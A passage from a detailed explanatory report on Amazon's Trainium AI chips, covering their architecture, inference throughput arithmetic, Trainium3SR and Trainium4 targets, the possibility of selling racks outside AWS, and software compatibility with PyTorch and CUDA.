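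The change in incentives supports them. A rack can earn Amazon more in rent than in a sale, so an executive responsible for AWS's results would want to keep it, particularly if the buyer might otherwise have rented it. An executive responsible for chips would be more willing to sell, because a sale brings in money sooner and wins a customer who may never have wanted AWS. Both executives report to Jassy, so he can settle the matter for Amazon as a whole.

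Jassy gave different reasons at the time. He wanted DeSantis to concentrate on the new technologies, and he saw advantages in improving models, chips and cloud software together. He did not mention selling chips outside AWS, and such a plan would not explain why he put AI models and quantum computing in the same organisation as the chip group. He came closest when he said, in general terms, that Amazon often starts a business where the first need arises and later considers where it would best grow. That could apply to a chip group that had outgrown its first customer, but also to the other two teams.

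Later comments from Amazon's executives also suggest that the company had no settled plan. Four months later, Jassy called outside sales only "quite possible". When Erlichman asked about them for his June profile, Diamant said the company was constantly discussing the idea. He said Amazon could rent out the chips "or we can deliver servers to our customers", but it had nothing to announce yet. The executives may have been hiding a decision, as companies often do, but the simpler explanation is that Amazon had not made one.

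The claim about a separate profit and loss is also less certain than Xie and colleagues suggest. They infer it from the reporting line, but a company can change who reports to whom without changing its accounting. In June, Erlichman wrote that revenue from renting out the chips still flowed through the cloud business. Annapurna could have its own accounts inside Amazon if AWS paid it an internal price for each chip, but its profit would then depend largely on the price Amazon set.

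The reorganisation probably made outside sales easier without being designed to. It put the chip group under DeSantis, who could take the idea straight to Jassy. He has since begun to add roles that a chip designer with one customer doesn't need. The clearest example is Clayville, whom he brought back to plan the sales strategy.

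## How do Trainium chips and servers work?

A Trainium chip does most of its arithmetic in arrays of small multipliers, and much of the rest of the chip supplies those arrays with numbers. Each Trainium3 chip has eight identical processors, called NeuronCores, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold 144 gigabytes in total. AWS's specifications table lists the memory's speed as 4.9 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second, while its *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives 4.7.

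### One multiplication, from memory to result

To multiply two grids of numbers, a computer takes a row from the first and a column from the second, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the products. A row of 2 and 3 and a column of 4 and 5 give 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, which is one number in the result. A language model's grids have thousands of rows and columns, so a NeuronCore works through them in blocks. In the chip's 8-bit format, one instruction can multiply a block of 128 by 512 numbers by another of 512 by 512. The first block might hold some of a model's weights, and the second might hold data for 512 tokens of a prompt.

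The weights start in HBM. The chip has 128 data-movement engines, which copy the block into the core's state buffer (SBUF), 32 megabytes of memory on the chip itself. The eight cores' buffers total 256 megabytes. HBM holds nearly 600 times as much, so the buffers can hold only the part of a model that the chip is about to use, but they are much faster. *Neuron Learning Notes* (2026) gives rough speeds of 10 terabytes a second for the buffer and 0.5 for the core's share of HBM, in a core with a slightly smaller buffer.

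Next, the core loads the weights into its tensor engine, a square array of 128 by 128 multiplying units. Each unit holds four weights. The core then streams the token data across the array. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products to a running total, and passes the total to the next unit. Engineers call this a systolic array, after the pumping of the heart. The design saves time and power because the core fetches each number once and many units use it.

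The chip's headline speed follows from the size of the array, which has 16,384 units. Each unit does four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and there are 2.4 billion cycles a second. That comes to about 315 trillion operations a second for one core and 2,517 trillion for all eight. At that rate, one core completes the example's roughly 67 million operations in a fifth of a microsecond.

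The totals go into a second on-chip memory, the partial sum buffer (PSUM). The example covers only 512 of a layer's inputs, and a real layer might have 8,192. The core would then multiply 16 pairs of blocks in turn, adding each set of totals to those already in the buffer. This lets it compute the finished result without sending partial totals back to HBM.

Other engines in the core then take the result from the partial sum buffer and perform the model's steps between multiplications. In Ergo, for example, one such step replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest, according to Xie and colleagues. The core writes the output to the state buffer for the next multiplication, or back to HBM if it won't be used soon. *1.3 Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* explains that the engines can work at the same time, so the multiplying array can process one block while another engine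 finishes the previous one.

These other engines are far slower than the array. The vector engine, which handles sums and averages over many numbers, performs 1.2 trillion operations a second, about 1/260 of the tensor engine's rate. A step with little arithmetic can therefore delay a core if one of the slower engines has to do it. AWS gave Trainium3 a new instruction that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the older one, because models use many exponentials to determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one.

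Trainium3's peak speed also depends on using numbers with few bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the chip stores numbers in groups of 32 with a shared scale, which lets a group of very small weights keep its detail. In this format Trainium3 is almost twice as fast as Trainium2, at 2,517 trillion operations a second against 1,299 trillion. With 16-bit numbers, which many developers still use for training, it is barely faster (671 trillion against 667 trillion). Four-bit numbers take half the memory of 8-bit ones, but Trainium3 does not calculate with them any faster.

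Programs seldom reach a chip's peak computing power. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) reports that the start-up Odyssey used more than 85% of Trainium3's computing power while running its model of simulated worlds. That figure is high, but it applies only to some computation-heavy tasks.

### Blocks of data instead of threads

A GPU instead divides its work into threads, short sequences of instructions that each handle a few numbers, and keeps many thousands of them going at once. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, the hardware switches to another. This design suits graphics, because a program can work out the colour of each pixel more or less separately.

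Nvidia's thread-based design suits large multiplications less well, so the company has added hardware to compensate. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) lists the main additions. Nvidia's Volta generation brought units that multiply small blocks, Hopper brought an engine that moves blocks between HBM and on-chip memory, and Blackwell brought a memory for accumulating results. Their counterparts in Trainium are, respectively, the multiplying array, the data-movement engines and the partial sum buffer. The two designs have grown more alike, although Annapurna designed Trainium around blocks from the start and Nvidia added support for them later.

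Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis measured the difference and found that Trainium3 can read HBM at full speed even when it fetches data in small pieces, and that Nvidia's GPUs can't. Bshara, Diamant and other Annapurna engineers taught them the architecture and checked the experiments, which is a reason for some caution. But the researchers have published the benchmark's code, so Nvidia's engineers can run it too.

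Trainium's approach complicates the software. In the Trainium2 core, software manages the on-chip memory, according to AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture*. A program must arrange in advance which block to load, when to load it and where to put it, whereas a GPU's hardware handles more of this as the program runs. A good plan keeps the array busy almost all the time, but until recently such plans were hard to write.

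### How 144 chips work as one machine

When a model is too large for one chip, engineers divide its grids among several. If each of eight chips holds an eighth of the inputs to a layer, each can compute only part of every total, and the chips must add their parts together before the next layer can begin. Trainium3 has 20 small cores that only manage these exchanges, so the NeuronCores can do other arithmetic at the same time.

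The wiring between the chips has changed since Trainium2. SemiAnalysis describes the largest Trainium2 machine as 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 block, with each chip connected to six neighbours and the opposite faces of the block joined. A message to the farthest chip had to pass through five others. Trainium3 UltraServers use switches instead, so any chip can reach any other without going through a third. AWS says the new network also doubles the bandwidth between chips, to 2,560 gigabytes a second for each chip according to its specifications.

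Direct connections matter more for mixture-of-experts models like Ergo. Each of Ergo's expert layers has 256 blocks of weights, called experts. For every token, the model picks eight of them and also uses one that all tokens share. The chosen experts may be on any of the chips and change from token to token, so nobody can plan in advance which chips will need to exchange data.

An UltraServer's maximum speed is the speed of one chip times the number of chips. Each chip can do 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 144 chips can do 362,448 trillion, or about 0.36 quintillion, which matches the figure in Tom's Hardware. Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3* gives the total memory as about 20.7 terabytes and its combined speed as about 706 terabytes a second, both also 144 times the figures for one chip. An UltraServer reaches these three maximums only if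 every chip is busy and none is waiting for another.

According to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), a Trainium3 UltraServer has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. More of the gain comes from the increase from 64 to 144 chips, which multiplies performance by 2.25, than from the faster chip, which multiplies it by about 1.94. Amazon also relies on using more chips to compete with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is nearly twice as fast as Trainium3 on 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system has only 72 chips, so Amazon's system is slightly faster overall.

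Links between UltraServers are much slower than those inside. AWS gives each UltraServer up to 28.8 terabits a second of outside bandwidth, or 25 gigabytes a second for each of its 144 chips. Even if the figure of 2,560 gigabytes a second inside includes traffic in both directions and the 25 covers only one, a chip can exchange data about fifty times faster within its UltraServer than beyond it. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one UltraServer, and the number of chips it holds limits how finely they can divide a model.

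### Prefill, decode and the speed of memory

The two stages of inference use the same chips very differently. With Ergo, for example, at least eight Trainium3 chips are needed to hold the model at one byte per weight. Each token in a prompt needs about 110 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 55 billion parameters it uses. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs about 1.1 quadrillion operations, excluding the work of relating the tokens to one another. Eight chips at full speed would take about 55 milliseconds to do them.

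The chips must also read the weights. Different tokens use different experts, so 10,000 tokens together use practically the whole model, or 1,100 gigabytes. But the chips can read each weight once and apply it to every token that uses it. At 4.9 terabytes a second per chip, the reading takes only 28 milliseconds, and the chips can calculate at the same time. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by how fast the multipliers work.

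Decode can't share the reading this way, because the model must finish each token before starting the next. For a single user, the chips must reread all the weights in use for every token, which is 55 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A single chip reads 4,900 gigabytes a second, so its memory would allow at most about 89 tokens a second (4,900 / 55). The reading would take 11 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic only 0.04 milliseconds, so the multipliers would be idle more than 99% of the time.

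Ergo is too large to fit on one chip. When it is split across eight, each chip reads only its own share of the weights. If the shares were equal, the limit would rise to about 710 tokens a second. Amazon reports a little over 400 tokens a second for Ergo on Trainium3 alone, which would require the full memory speed of four and a half chips. Dotson writes that models of similar ability generally run at less than half the speed Amazon reports.

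By the same reasoning, a full UltraServer could produce nearly 13,000 tokens a second for one user. In practice it would fall far short, partly because some chips would have more expert data to read than others. For example, if each of eight chips holds 32 of a layer's 256 experts and eight experts are chosen at random, on average only about five of the chips hold any of the chosen experts. The layer can't finish until the chip with the most to read is done. Engineers can even out the reading by splitting every expert across all eight chips, but then the chips must exchange more partial results.

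Those exchanges take time however fast the memory is. Suppose a model has 60 layers, the chips exchange results twice in each, and an exchange takes 5 microseconds. The 120 exchanges add 0.6 milliseconds to every token, which limits the model to about 1,700 tokens a second even if reading the weights took no time. Adding chips leaves each one with less to read, but it doesn't shorten the exchanges and may lengthen them.

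Serving many users at once makes better use of the memory. If 100 users are each waiting for a token, the eight chips can read each expert once for everyone who needs it. Together the 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts, so the chips would read roughly 1,050 gigabytes instead of 5,500. That takes 27 milliseconds. The chips then produce about 3,700 tokens a second in total, five times the limit for one user, but each user gets only 37 a second. An operator therefore has to weigh the speed of each answer against its cost.

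These figures all assume one byte per weight. Trainium3 can also store weights in 4 bits and expand them to 8 for the arithmetic, which AWS says doubles the rate at which it loads them. Ergo would then need to load only about 28 gigabytes per token, and the limits for a single user would double. The chips must also read the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far that grows with every token. Ergo's design slows this growth, because three-quarters of the layers that use the cache read only the entries for recent tokens.

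### Trainium3SR and the jump to 2,200 tokens

Trainium3SR, which Amazon announced on December 1, 2026, speeds up decode by keeping a model's weights in memory on the chip. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes the chips that take over from Trainium3 as rich in static random-access memory (SRAM). Some accounts use "Trainium3SR" for the whole system, and others for the new chip alone.

SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, made in the same silicon as the multipliers. HBM needs only one transistor and a tiny capacitor for each bit, so it holds far more in the same space, but data takes longer to arrive because HBM is outside the chip. Trainium3's on-chip buffers are also SRAM, but they are too small to hold a model. At one byte per weight, holding Ergo would take the buffers of about 4,100 Trainium3 chips.

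Memory takes up much more of the new chip's area. 金融界 reports that a group of these chips can hold an entire model without outside memory, but the group must be large. If each chip had 1 gigabyte of SRAM, for example, Ergo would need 1,100 chips, or 550 with 4-bit weights, compared with eight Trainium3 chips. Amazon is using a lot of silicon to answer each user faster, which makes sense only where customers will pay more for speed.

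Once Trainium3 has processed the prompt and built the KV cache, it passes the job to the SRAM chips over AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter network. For AI agents, 凤凰网 reports that a Graviton5 processor runs programs and searches databases when the model's output calls for it. The handover takes time, but it happens only once per answer, while faster decode saves time on every token.

With the new chips, Ergo's output rises from about 400 tokens a second to a peak of 2,200. A person reading a 500-token reply would hardly notice, because even at the slower speed it takes just over a second. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens of code and reasoning before replying would take 45 seconds instead of more than four minutes.

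The gain is much smaller than the improvement in memory speed. LeMagIT reports that the new memory is 58 times faster. If that compares one SRAM chip with one Trainium3 chip, each new chip reads about 284 terabytes a second. That would be enough for more than 5,000 tokens a second on Ergo if the model could fit on one chip. Since Ergo peaks at 2,200 tokens a second with many such chips, memory speed is probably no longer the main limit. The main limit now is most likely the time the chips take to pass results to each other, which matters more when a model is spread over hundreds of them.

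The 2,200 figure also comes from Amazon, for a model it designed together with the chip. It is a peak, so it may have been reached on text that is easy to predict. Many inference systems have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check them in a single pass, which works best on repetitive text such as computer code. Typical speeds could be well below the peak, and other developers' models may gain less until Amazon has tuned the system for them. Amazon plans to do that for more models on Bedrock, including its partners' models.

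### Trainium4's targets and date

AWS raised its goals for Trainium4 between December 2025 and December 2026. The earlier goals come from Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*, and the later ones from Haranas. AWS stated both sets as multiples of Trainium3, so the amounts in the table are Trainium3's figures multiplied accordingly.

| For one chip | Trainium3 | Trainium4 target, 2025 | Trainium4 target, 2026 |
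|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second | 2,517 trillion | About 15,100 trillion (6 times) | About 25,200 trillion (10 times) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB a second | 19.6 TB a second (4 times) | 24.5 TB a second (5 times) |
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB (2 times) | 288 GB (2 times) |

The tenfold figure is for 4-bit numbers, which Trainium3 processes no faster than 8-bit ones, so it slightly overstates Trainium4's improvement. When AWS announced Trainium4 in December 2025, it promised six times Trainium3's speed at 4 bits but three times at 8 bits. If that ratio still holds, Trainium4 will be about five times as fast as Trainium3 at 8 bits. That would still be a large gain for one generation, since Trainium3 was about twice as fast as Trainium2.

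Memory bandwidth will grow half as much as 4-bit computing, so prefill should speed up more than decode. With one user running Ergo at one byte per weight, each Trainium4 chip's memory would allow about 445 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Trainium3. Four Trainium4 chips could hold the model, while Trainium3 needs eight. Even so, AWS plans to let Trainium4 offload decode to the SRAM chips, as Trainium3 does, which suggests AWS expects HBM to remain too slow for the fastest services.

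AWS also says that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient. If a chip did ten times the work with half the energy per operation, it would use five times as much power as Trainium3. This matters to data centre designers, because either Trainium4 will need much more electricity and cooling per chip, or AWS measured efficiency on a different kind of work from the one behind the tenfold figure.

Up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips will be able to work as one closely linked group, eight times as many as in a Trainium3 UltraServer, and each chip will have twice the link bandwidth. At the target speed, a full group would do about 29 quintillion 4-bit operations a second. 凤凰网 reports that AWS has built spare parts into the design so that a long training run can continue when something fails, which matters more as the group gets larger. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that AWS would also support NVLink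 Fusion with Trainium4. NVLink Fusion lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's connections, but AWS's latest figures are for its own links.

Some of Trainium4's gains will come from a new way of storing numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and the simplest method spaces them evenly, although most of a model's weights cluster near the middle of the range. AWS estimates that evenly spaced values use only 78% of the 4 bits, and that placing more values near the middle raises this to 84%. Its new method, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding, encodes up to 256 numbers together and reaches 98%. The chip decodes them in hardware, so the multipliers lose almost no time.

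A customer could use this to get better answers from 4-bit weights or to drop to 3 bits at similar quality, which would cut the data Ergo reads per token to about 21 gigabytes. In AWS's tests, the method also shrank the KV cache to less than a third of its size with almost no effect on quality. The same memory could then hold three and a half times as much conversation, allowing longer sessions or more users. These are AWS's own tests of a chip that customers cannot yet use.

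Garman puts the first Trainium4 UltraServers in the second half of 2027. Anyone who reports that the chip is only a few months away has probably confused it with Trainium3SR, for which AWS has promised more capacity over the next few months.

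## What would a customer receive, and what must Amazon build to deliver it?

The first outside customers would probably receive complete Trainium systems that Amazon had already assembled and tested, not loose chips. Bloomberg's November feature described ready-to-use systems. EconoTimes reported that Amazon did not confirm that format. But it fits earlier statements from 2026, when Jassy wrote about selling racks and Diamant described delivering servers.

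### A chip, a server or a rack

The smallest thing Amazon could sell is a bare chip, a package containing the Trainium silicon and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Before a customer could use it, someone would have to design a board that supplies a large current at a very low voltage, attach a cooler, add an ordinary processor and write the software that starts the machine. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro do much of this work for Nvidia's accelerators. Amazon could look for similar partners, but it would have to teach them about a chip that few people outside Amazon and its suppliers have handled.

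A Trainium3 server is a working computer with four Trainium chips, a Graviton processor and a total of 576 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. That is enough memory for a fairly large model, but Ergo would need two of these servers with fast links between them. Selling single servers would also give up Trainium's main advantage, the large number of chips Amazon links together.

With a rack-scale system, the customer gets the servers along with the switches, cables and power supplies that join them into one machine. One UltraServer can take up more than one rack. *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that large buyers mostly want equipment that works out of the box. Selling whole systems is also easier for Amazon, because if it sells only one or two configurations, its engineers can reproduce a customer's fault in Austin instead of guessing how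 another company's board behaves. But the smallest possible order is large, which rules out many companies that might have tried a single server.

### Trainium3 or Trainium4?

Reports differ on which generation Amazon will sell first. According to Xie and colleagues, Jassy said on the October call that outside sales of Trainium3 would happen in 2027. Other outlets quote a sentence in which he said only "Trainium", and 鲍's account of the call doesn't name a generation either. SemiAnalysis, which published Xie's article, has good contacts at Annapurna and may well be right that the product is Trainium3. TechSpot mentions two generations as future competitors to Nvidia.

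The first deliveries will probably be Trainium3, given the timing. The systems Amazon was testing in outside data centres in November 2026 were almost certainly not Trainium4 UltraServers, because AWS doesn't expect the first of those until the second half of 2027. By then AWS will have run Trainium3 for about two years and will know how it tends to fail. AWS customers who have reserved Trainium4 would also have reason to complain if Amazon sent the early machines to somebody else.

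On the other hand, few companies will want to buy a two-year-old accelerator just as its successor arrives. If Trainium4 meets AWS's targets, a buyer would probably need about five Trainium3 chips to match one Trainium4, and together those five would use twice as much electricity. Trainium3 would be the better purchase only if each chip cost less than a fifth as much as a Trainium4.

Amazon may sell both, with a few Trainium3 systems around the end of 2027 and Trainium4 in larger numbers in 2028. Starting with Trainium3 would let it learn from early mistakes on hardware it already knows.

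### What AWS now does around the chip

DeSantis said at the AI Infra Summit in September 2026 that customers who get specialised hardware through the cloud "don't have to build a server and build a supply chain" (Amazon, 2026). Customers who buy Trainium chips to run outside Amazon's cloud lose much of that convenience, and Amazon has to replace it with products and services it hasn't needed before.

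Without power specifications from Amazon, a buyer can only estimate how much power a system will draw. If each chip and its share of the other equipment used 1.2 kilowatts, a 144-chip UltraServer would draw about 173 kilowatts, which is more than a dozen racks of ordinary servers typically use.

Nearly all of that becomes heat. Fans would have to move about 14 cubic metres of air a second to remove it, if the air warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. About 4 litres of water a second would do the same. Many older data centres lack the necessary pipes and wiring. AWS can design its own racks and buildings together, but the racks it sells must work in buildings with different voltages, water temperatures and floor strengths. Amazon could offer a less dense version for older buildings, but it would then have another product to test and support.

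An UltraServer would come with its internal network links. The links between UltraServers are harder to supply, because AWS uses its own Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network for them. In remarks quoted by Haranas about why customers run Nvidia chips on AWS, Garman listed EFA and Nitro's security among the things "you can only get here". Trainium servers on AWS also use both.

EFA breaks a message into packets, sends them over many routes at once and reassembles them at the other end, so one congested switch delays only part of the message. AWS has tuned its network for this, but a buyer may have switches from Cisco or Arista that handle congestion differently. If a training step takes ten seconds of arithmetic and two seconds of waiting for the network, halving the network's speed would add two seconds, and the chips would do 14% less work in the same time.

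Amazon could sell EFA with its racks or make Trainium run well on other networks. Its tests with other makers' network equipment suggest that it is at least considering supporting other networks. AWS's own network is becoming more unusual. 凤凰网 reports that at re:Invent AWS presented a data-centre network inspired by the brain's neural networks and a box that rearranges optical fibres without electricity. A buyer would have to do without these unless Amazon sold them too.

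AWS developed Nitro partly because customers were sharing machines. Programs on a shared server compete for the processor's caches and data channels, which no system divides perfectly. DeSantis said that some early EC2 customers kept asking for the performance of a whole physical server.

A company that doesn't share its racks needs less of this. It still needs Nitro's other functions, such as checking that a server starts with genuine software, encrypting data and connecting the server to storage. In an AWS data centre, AWS's central software controls the Nitro cards. After a sale, a computer on the buyer's premises would have to do that, and the buyer would presumably want to hold the encryption keys. Amazon could write a local controller for the cards, or replace them with standard network cards and redesign the server around those. Neither TechSpot nor Faisal reports which it has chosen.

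A customer that owns Trainium servers would need software to manage them. For customers who rent, AWS's software tracks every machine, detects faults and takes bad servers out of use. An owner could use open-source programs such as Kubernetes and Slurm to distribute work across the servers, but would still need tools designed for Trainium chips.

Some of these tools already exist. Amazon says Trainium has a profiler built into the hardware that records detailed measurements of real workloads without interfering with them. An owner could use the records to find out why a job was slow, or send them to Amazon. A bank or a defence ministry might refuse to send them, and would then need its own experts. AWS is also publishing the source code for most of its Trainium software, according to SemiAnalysis. The main purpose is to attract developers, but an owner could also use the code to find a bug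 without waiting for Amazon.

**Spare parts and repairs.** Because AWS is so large, it needs few spare parts relative to the number of chips it runs. If each chip fails on average once every 50 years, a cluster of 500,000 chips would have about 383 failures every two weeks, with little variation. If a technician swaps the whole four-chip server after each failure and waits two weeks for a new one, AWS could keep 430 spare servers and run short only about 1% of the time. Those spares would add 0.3% to the cluster.

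The owner of one 144-chip system would expect only about three failures a year. To be as well protected against them as AWS, the owner would need one spare server, which is almost 3% of the system. Amazon could lower that cost by keeping shared stocks of spare servers near groups of customers. It would also need technicians who can travel to customers, or another company to do the repairs. Trainium4's built-in spare parts should help, because a system that keeps working after a fault can wait longer for repair.

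**Updates.** AWS can update its own machines whenever it wants, but outside owners will put off updates, and some will run their systems without an internet connection. Amazon would therefore have to support several software versions at once.

Owners who skip updates could miss new features as well as bug fixes. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that Trainium3's software would at first let programmers treat only one or two of the chip's cores as a single unit. Many researchers prefer to treat all eight that way, and AWS did not plan to support this until mid-2026. Amazon would also have to keep improving the software for old chips for longer than it might choose to in its own data centres. A company that buys Trainium3 in December 2027 and keeps it for five years will want updates until the end of 2032, seven years after AWS first rented the chip out.

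### How Amazon is preparing

Amazon chose Bshara and Diamant to lead the outside tests, which is a good sign because they can also change the design if they find a problem. A machine that has run only in AWS's buildings may depend on undocumented conditions, such as very steady power or a particular switch setting. Engineers usually discover these by moving the machine. TechSpot and Faisal both describe the tests without giving any results, so it is too early to say that Trainium works well elsewhere.

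Clayville's work on sales may be just as hard. A company that buys racks commits the money at the start, whereas AWS's corporate customers could start small and change their minds the next month. Before signing, the buyer will want an inspection of its building, a delivery date, a test that the system must pass on arrival and a promise about repairs. Clayville also has to work out who will sell the racks. AWS's sales staff already know most of the likely customers, but they may not be keen to sell a rack to a company that would otherwise have rented.

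Amazon has more experience with manufacturing. In September it announced that the server maker Wiwynn would expand a Texas factory that makes custom hardware for Amazon's infrastructure, creating nearly 1,000 jobs (Amazon, 2026). The announcement concerned Amazon's own needs, not outside sales. Still, delivering finished equipment to another company's building is a smaller step than setting up a factory. Amazon's harder problem is getting enough chips from TSMC.

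### Graviton could follow

Graviton might be the easier product to sell. A general-purpose processor is useful even in a single server, and much ordinary software already runs on Arm-based processors. Amazon could also sell it as a bare chip for other companies to build into their servers. Xie and colleagues see a big opportunity to sell the newest version, Graviton5, to outside customers.

Trainium3 servers contain Graviton chips, so if Amazon sells the servers unchanged, customers will receive both kinds of chip. Amazon will have begun selling Graviton, though only as a component of the servers.

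A separate Graviton business would face strong competitors. Intel and AMD already sell to nearly every server maker, and Arm now has its own processor. EconoTimes reports that orders for Arm's chip extend through 2027. Amazon says that Graviton offers 30% to 40% better price-performance than the alternatives. But Amazon sets the rental prices for Graviton servers, and often for the alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of how Graviton would compare if Amazon sold it.

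### Outposts and AI Factories

AWS already puts equipment in customers' buildings in two ways, and neither is an outright sale.

The older one is Outposts, which AWS introduced in 2019 for companies that need some computing close by, for example to control machines in a factory. AWS delivers a rack or a server, monitors it remotely and repairs it. The customer supplies the space, electricity and network connection, and pays for the capacity over a fixed term. AWS owns the equipment and takes it back at the end of the term. Before returning the equipment, the customer can make the stored data unreadable by destroying a small security device inside it.

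AI Factories are much larger. Constellation Research describes them as infrastructure that AWS builds, scales and manages for one customer. Garman said they work like "a private AWS region". A region is AWS's term for a group of its data centres in one area. It is unclear from Constellation's description who legally owns the hardware. AWS probably does, since it provides the systems as part of a service, but a large customer could negotiate different terms.

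| | Renting through AWS | Outposts | AI Factories | Outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the building and power | AWS | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who owns the hardware | AWS | AWS | Probably AWS | Customer |
| Who operates it | AWS | AWS | AWS | Customer, or a company it hires |
| What the customer pays for | Use | Capacity for a fixed term | A managed service | The machines |

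The difference would be clearest if the customer stopped doing business with Amazon. An Outposts customer would have to return the rack. An AI Factory customer would lose Amazon as the system's operator, and probably the hardware as well. A company that had bought Trainium racks could close its AWS account and keep using them, although it might have trouble getting parts and updates.

With AI Factories, AWS gets practice installing Trainium in buildings it doesn't own. It gets less practice letting customers run the equipment, because AWS still does that itself. Some buyers may not want to run it. If a company bought its racks and paid Amazon to operate them, the daily arrangement would be much like an AI Factory, but the company could switch to another operator and keep the machines.

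## Can software written for Nvidia chips run on Trainium?

Much of the software written for Nvidia chips can run on Trainium. Since October 2026, developers have been able to run many ordinary AI programs on Trainium by changing the device name in the code, although some run slowly or need a feature that Amazon hasn't built yet. Developers must rewrite code written directly in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its accelerators, before it can run on Trainium.

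Software problems are a bigger risk for companies that buy Trainium racks than for those that rent the chips through AWS. A renter whose program runs badly on Trainium can stop renting the chips and try Nvidia's instead, but a buyer has to fix the program or leave the rack idle.

### From a line of code to the chip

Most AI researchers write their models with PyTorch, a free library first developed at Meta for the programming language Python. With PyTorch, a developer can multiply two grids of numbers with one short instruction, without knowing how the chip does it.

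When the program reaches that instruction, PyTorch checks which device holds the data and runs a kernel for that device. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on one type of chip. An Nvidia GPU works in threads and Trainium works in blocks, so their kernels for the same multiplication can look completely different.

A developer can also use a compiler, which translates a large part of the model into chip instructions at once and can combine operations. Suppose a model adds a number to every value in a 1-gigabyte grid and then squares the results. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip reads and writes the grid twice, which moves 4 gigabytes. A combined kernel squares each value while it is still on the chip, so only 2 gigabytes move. On Trainium3, this would cut the data transfer time from about 0.8 milliseconds to about 0.4.

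### What CUDA supplies

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. CUDA includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, tools for finding errors and slow code, and large libraries of finished kernels. PyTorch uses those libraries whenever it runs on an Nvidia chip, so most AI developers depend on CUDA without writing CUDA code themselves.

Nvidia's engineers have improved the libraries for almost 20 years, and outside researchers have written many more kernels. One is FlashAttention, a fast way to calculate which earlier tokens matter to the current one. It came out for Nvidia GPUs in 2022, and anyone who wanted it on another chip had to write a new version.

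Researchers write for Nvidia's chips because they and their colleagues already have them. New methods therefore tend to work on Nvidia's chips first, which gives other companies a reason to buy them too. A company that switches also loses some of the value of its engineers' experience, including their knowledge of how to fix CUDA errors.

Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, has a fast-growing library of kernels. AWS (2026) lists 25 new experimental kernels in the October release, including a Trainium3 version of FlashAttention-2, which came out for Nvidia GPUs in 2023. Amazon already had other attention kernels, but adding 25 kernels in one release suggests that it had many left to build.

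### Direct control with the Neuron Kernel Interface

Amazon offers developers two ways to program Trainium. TechSpot's account of the Bloomberg feature calls them "hard mode" and "easy mode".

The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which is for writing kernels, is the hard tool to use. Programmers can use it to control what goes into the on-chip memory and the order in which the chip does its work. David Nalley, AWS's director of developer experience, says in *AWS to open source SDK for optimizing AI processor performance* that NKI is for developers who "need to squeeze every ounce of performance" from the chip.

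Few companies need that. TechSpot reports that Diamant expects Anthropic and OpenAI, which have committed billions of dollars to Trainium, to work hard on "the last 5% of performance". For a company that spends $1 billion a year on chips, 5% is worth $50 million, enough to employ more than 150 engineers at $300,000 each. A company that spends $1 million would gain only $50,000, less than the cost of one engineer.

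A developer can put an NKI kernel into a PyTorch model in place of the standard operations. To train the model, the developer must write a second version of the kernel that works backwards from the model's error to calculate how to adjust the model.

NKI is also still changing. In August 2026 AWS introduced a new way to write certain loops, and in October it told developers to convert their existing kernels to it. The October release also changed the default 8-bit number format in two of Amazon's library kernels. AWS warns that this alters results without an error message, so a company's model could behave slightly differently after an update.

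### TorchNeuron and the method it replaces

The easy option is TorchNeuron, which runs ordinary PyTorch code on Trainium. AWS first offered it to selected customers in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and released a public test version in October 2026.

Until then, Trainium customers used PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to a compiler that Google developed. PyTorch/XLA collected operations in a list instead of running each one immediately, then compiled and ran the whole list when it reached a marker in the code. Researchers moving a program from Nvidia's chips had to add these markers throughout. PyTorch/XLA also didn't work with PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among chips, so researchers had to learn a separate set. Chen and Patel write that people accustomed to CUDA had to relearn how to write a training loop, the part of a program that repeatedly adjusts the model.

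TorchNeuron makes Trainium an ordinary PyTorch device. A PyTorch program written for Nvidia's chips usually contains the command `.to("cuda")`, which moves the model onto the GPU. The developer changes it to `.to("neuron")`, and in the simplest cases that is the only change. Programs that use PyTorch's newer commands, which don't name a particular make of chip, need no change.

Amazon describes this as a single configuration change with no rewriting, according to Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026). That is slightly too simple, because if the program uses PyTorch's compiler, the developer must also add a line telling it to use Neuron, as *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues, 2026) explains. Neither change helps with a kernel written in CUDA.

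Developers can run the program in eager mode or compile it first. In eager mode, Trainium carries out each operation as the program reaches it, so a researcher can pause and inspect the intermediate values. Compiling takes time at the start but usually makes the model faster, which suits a finished model that will run for weeks.

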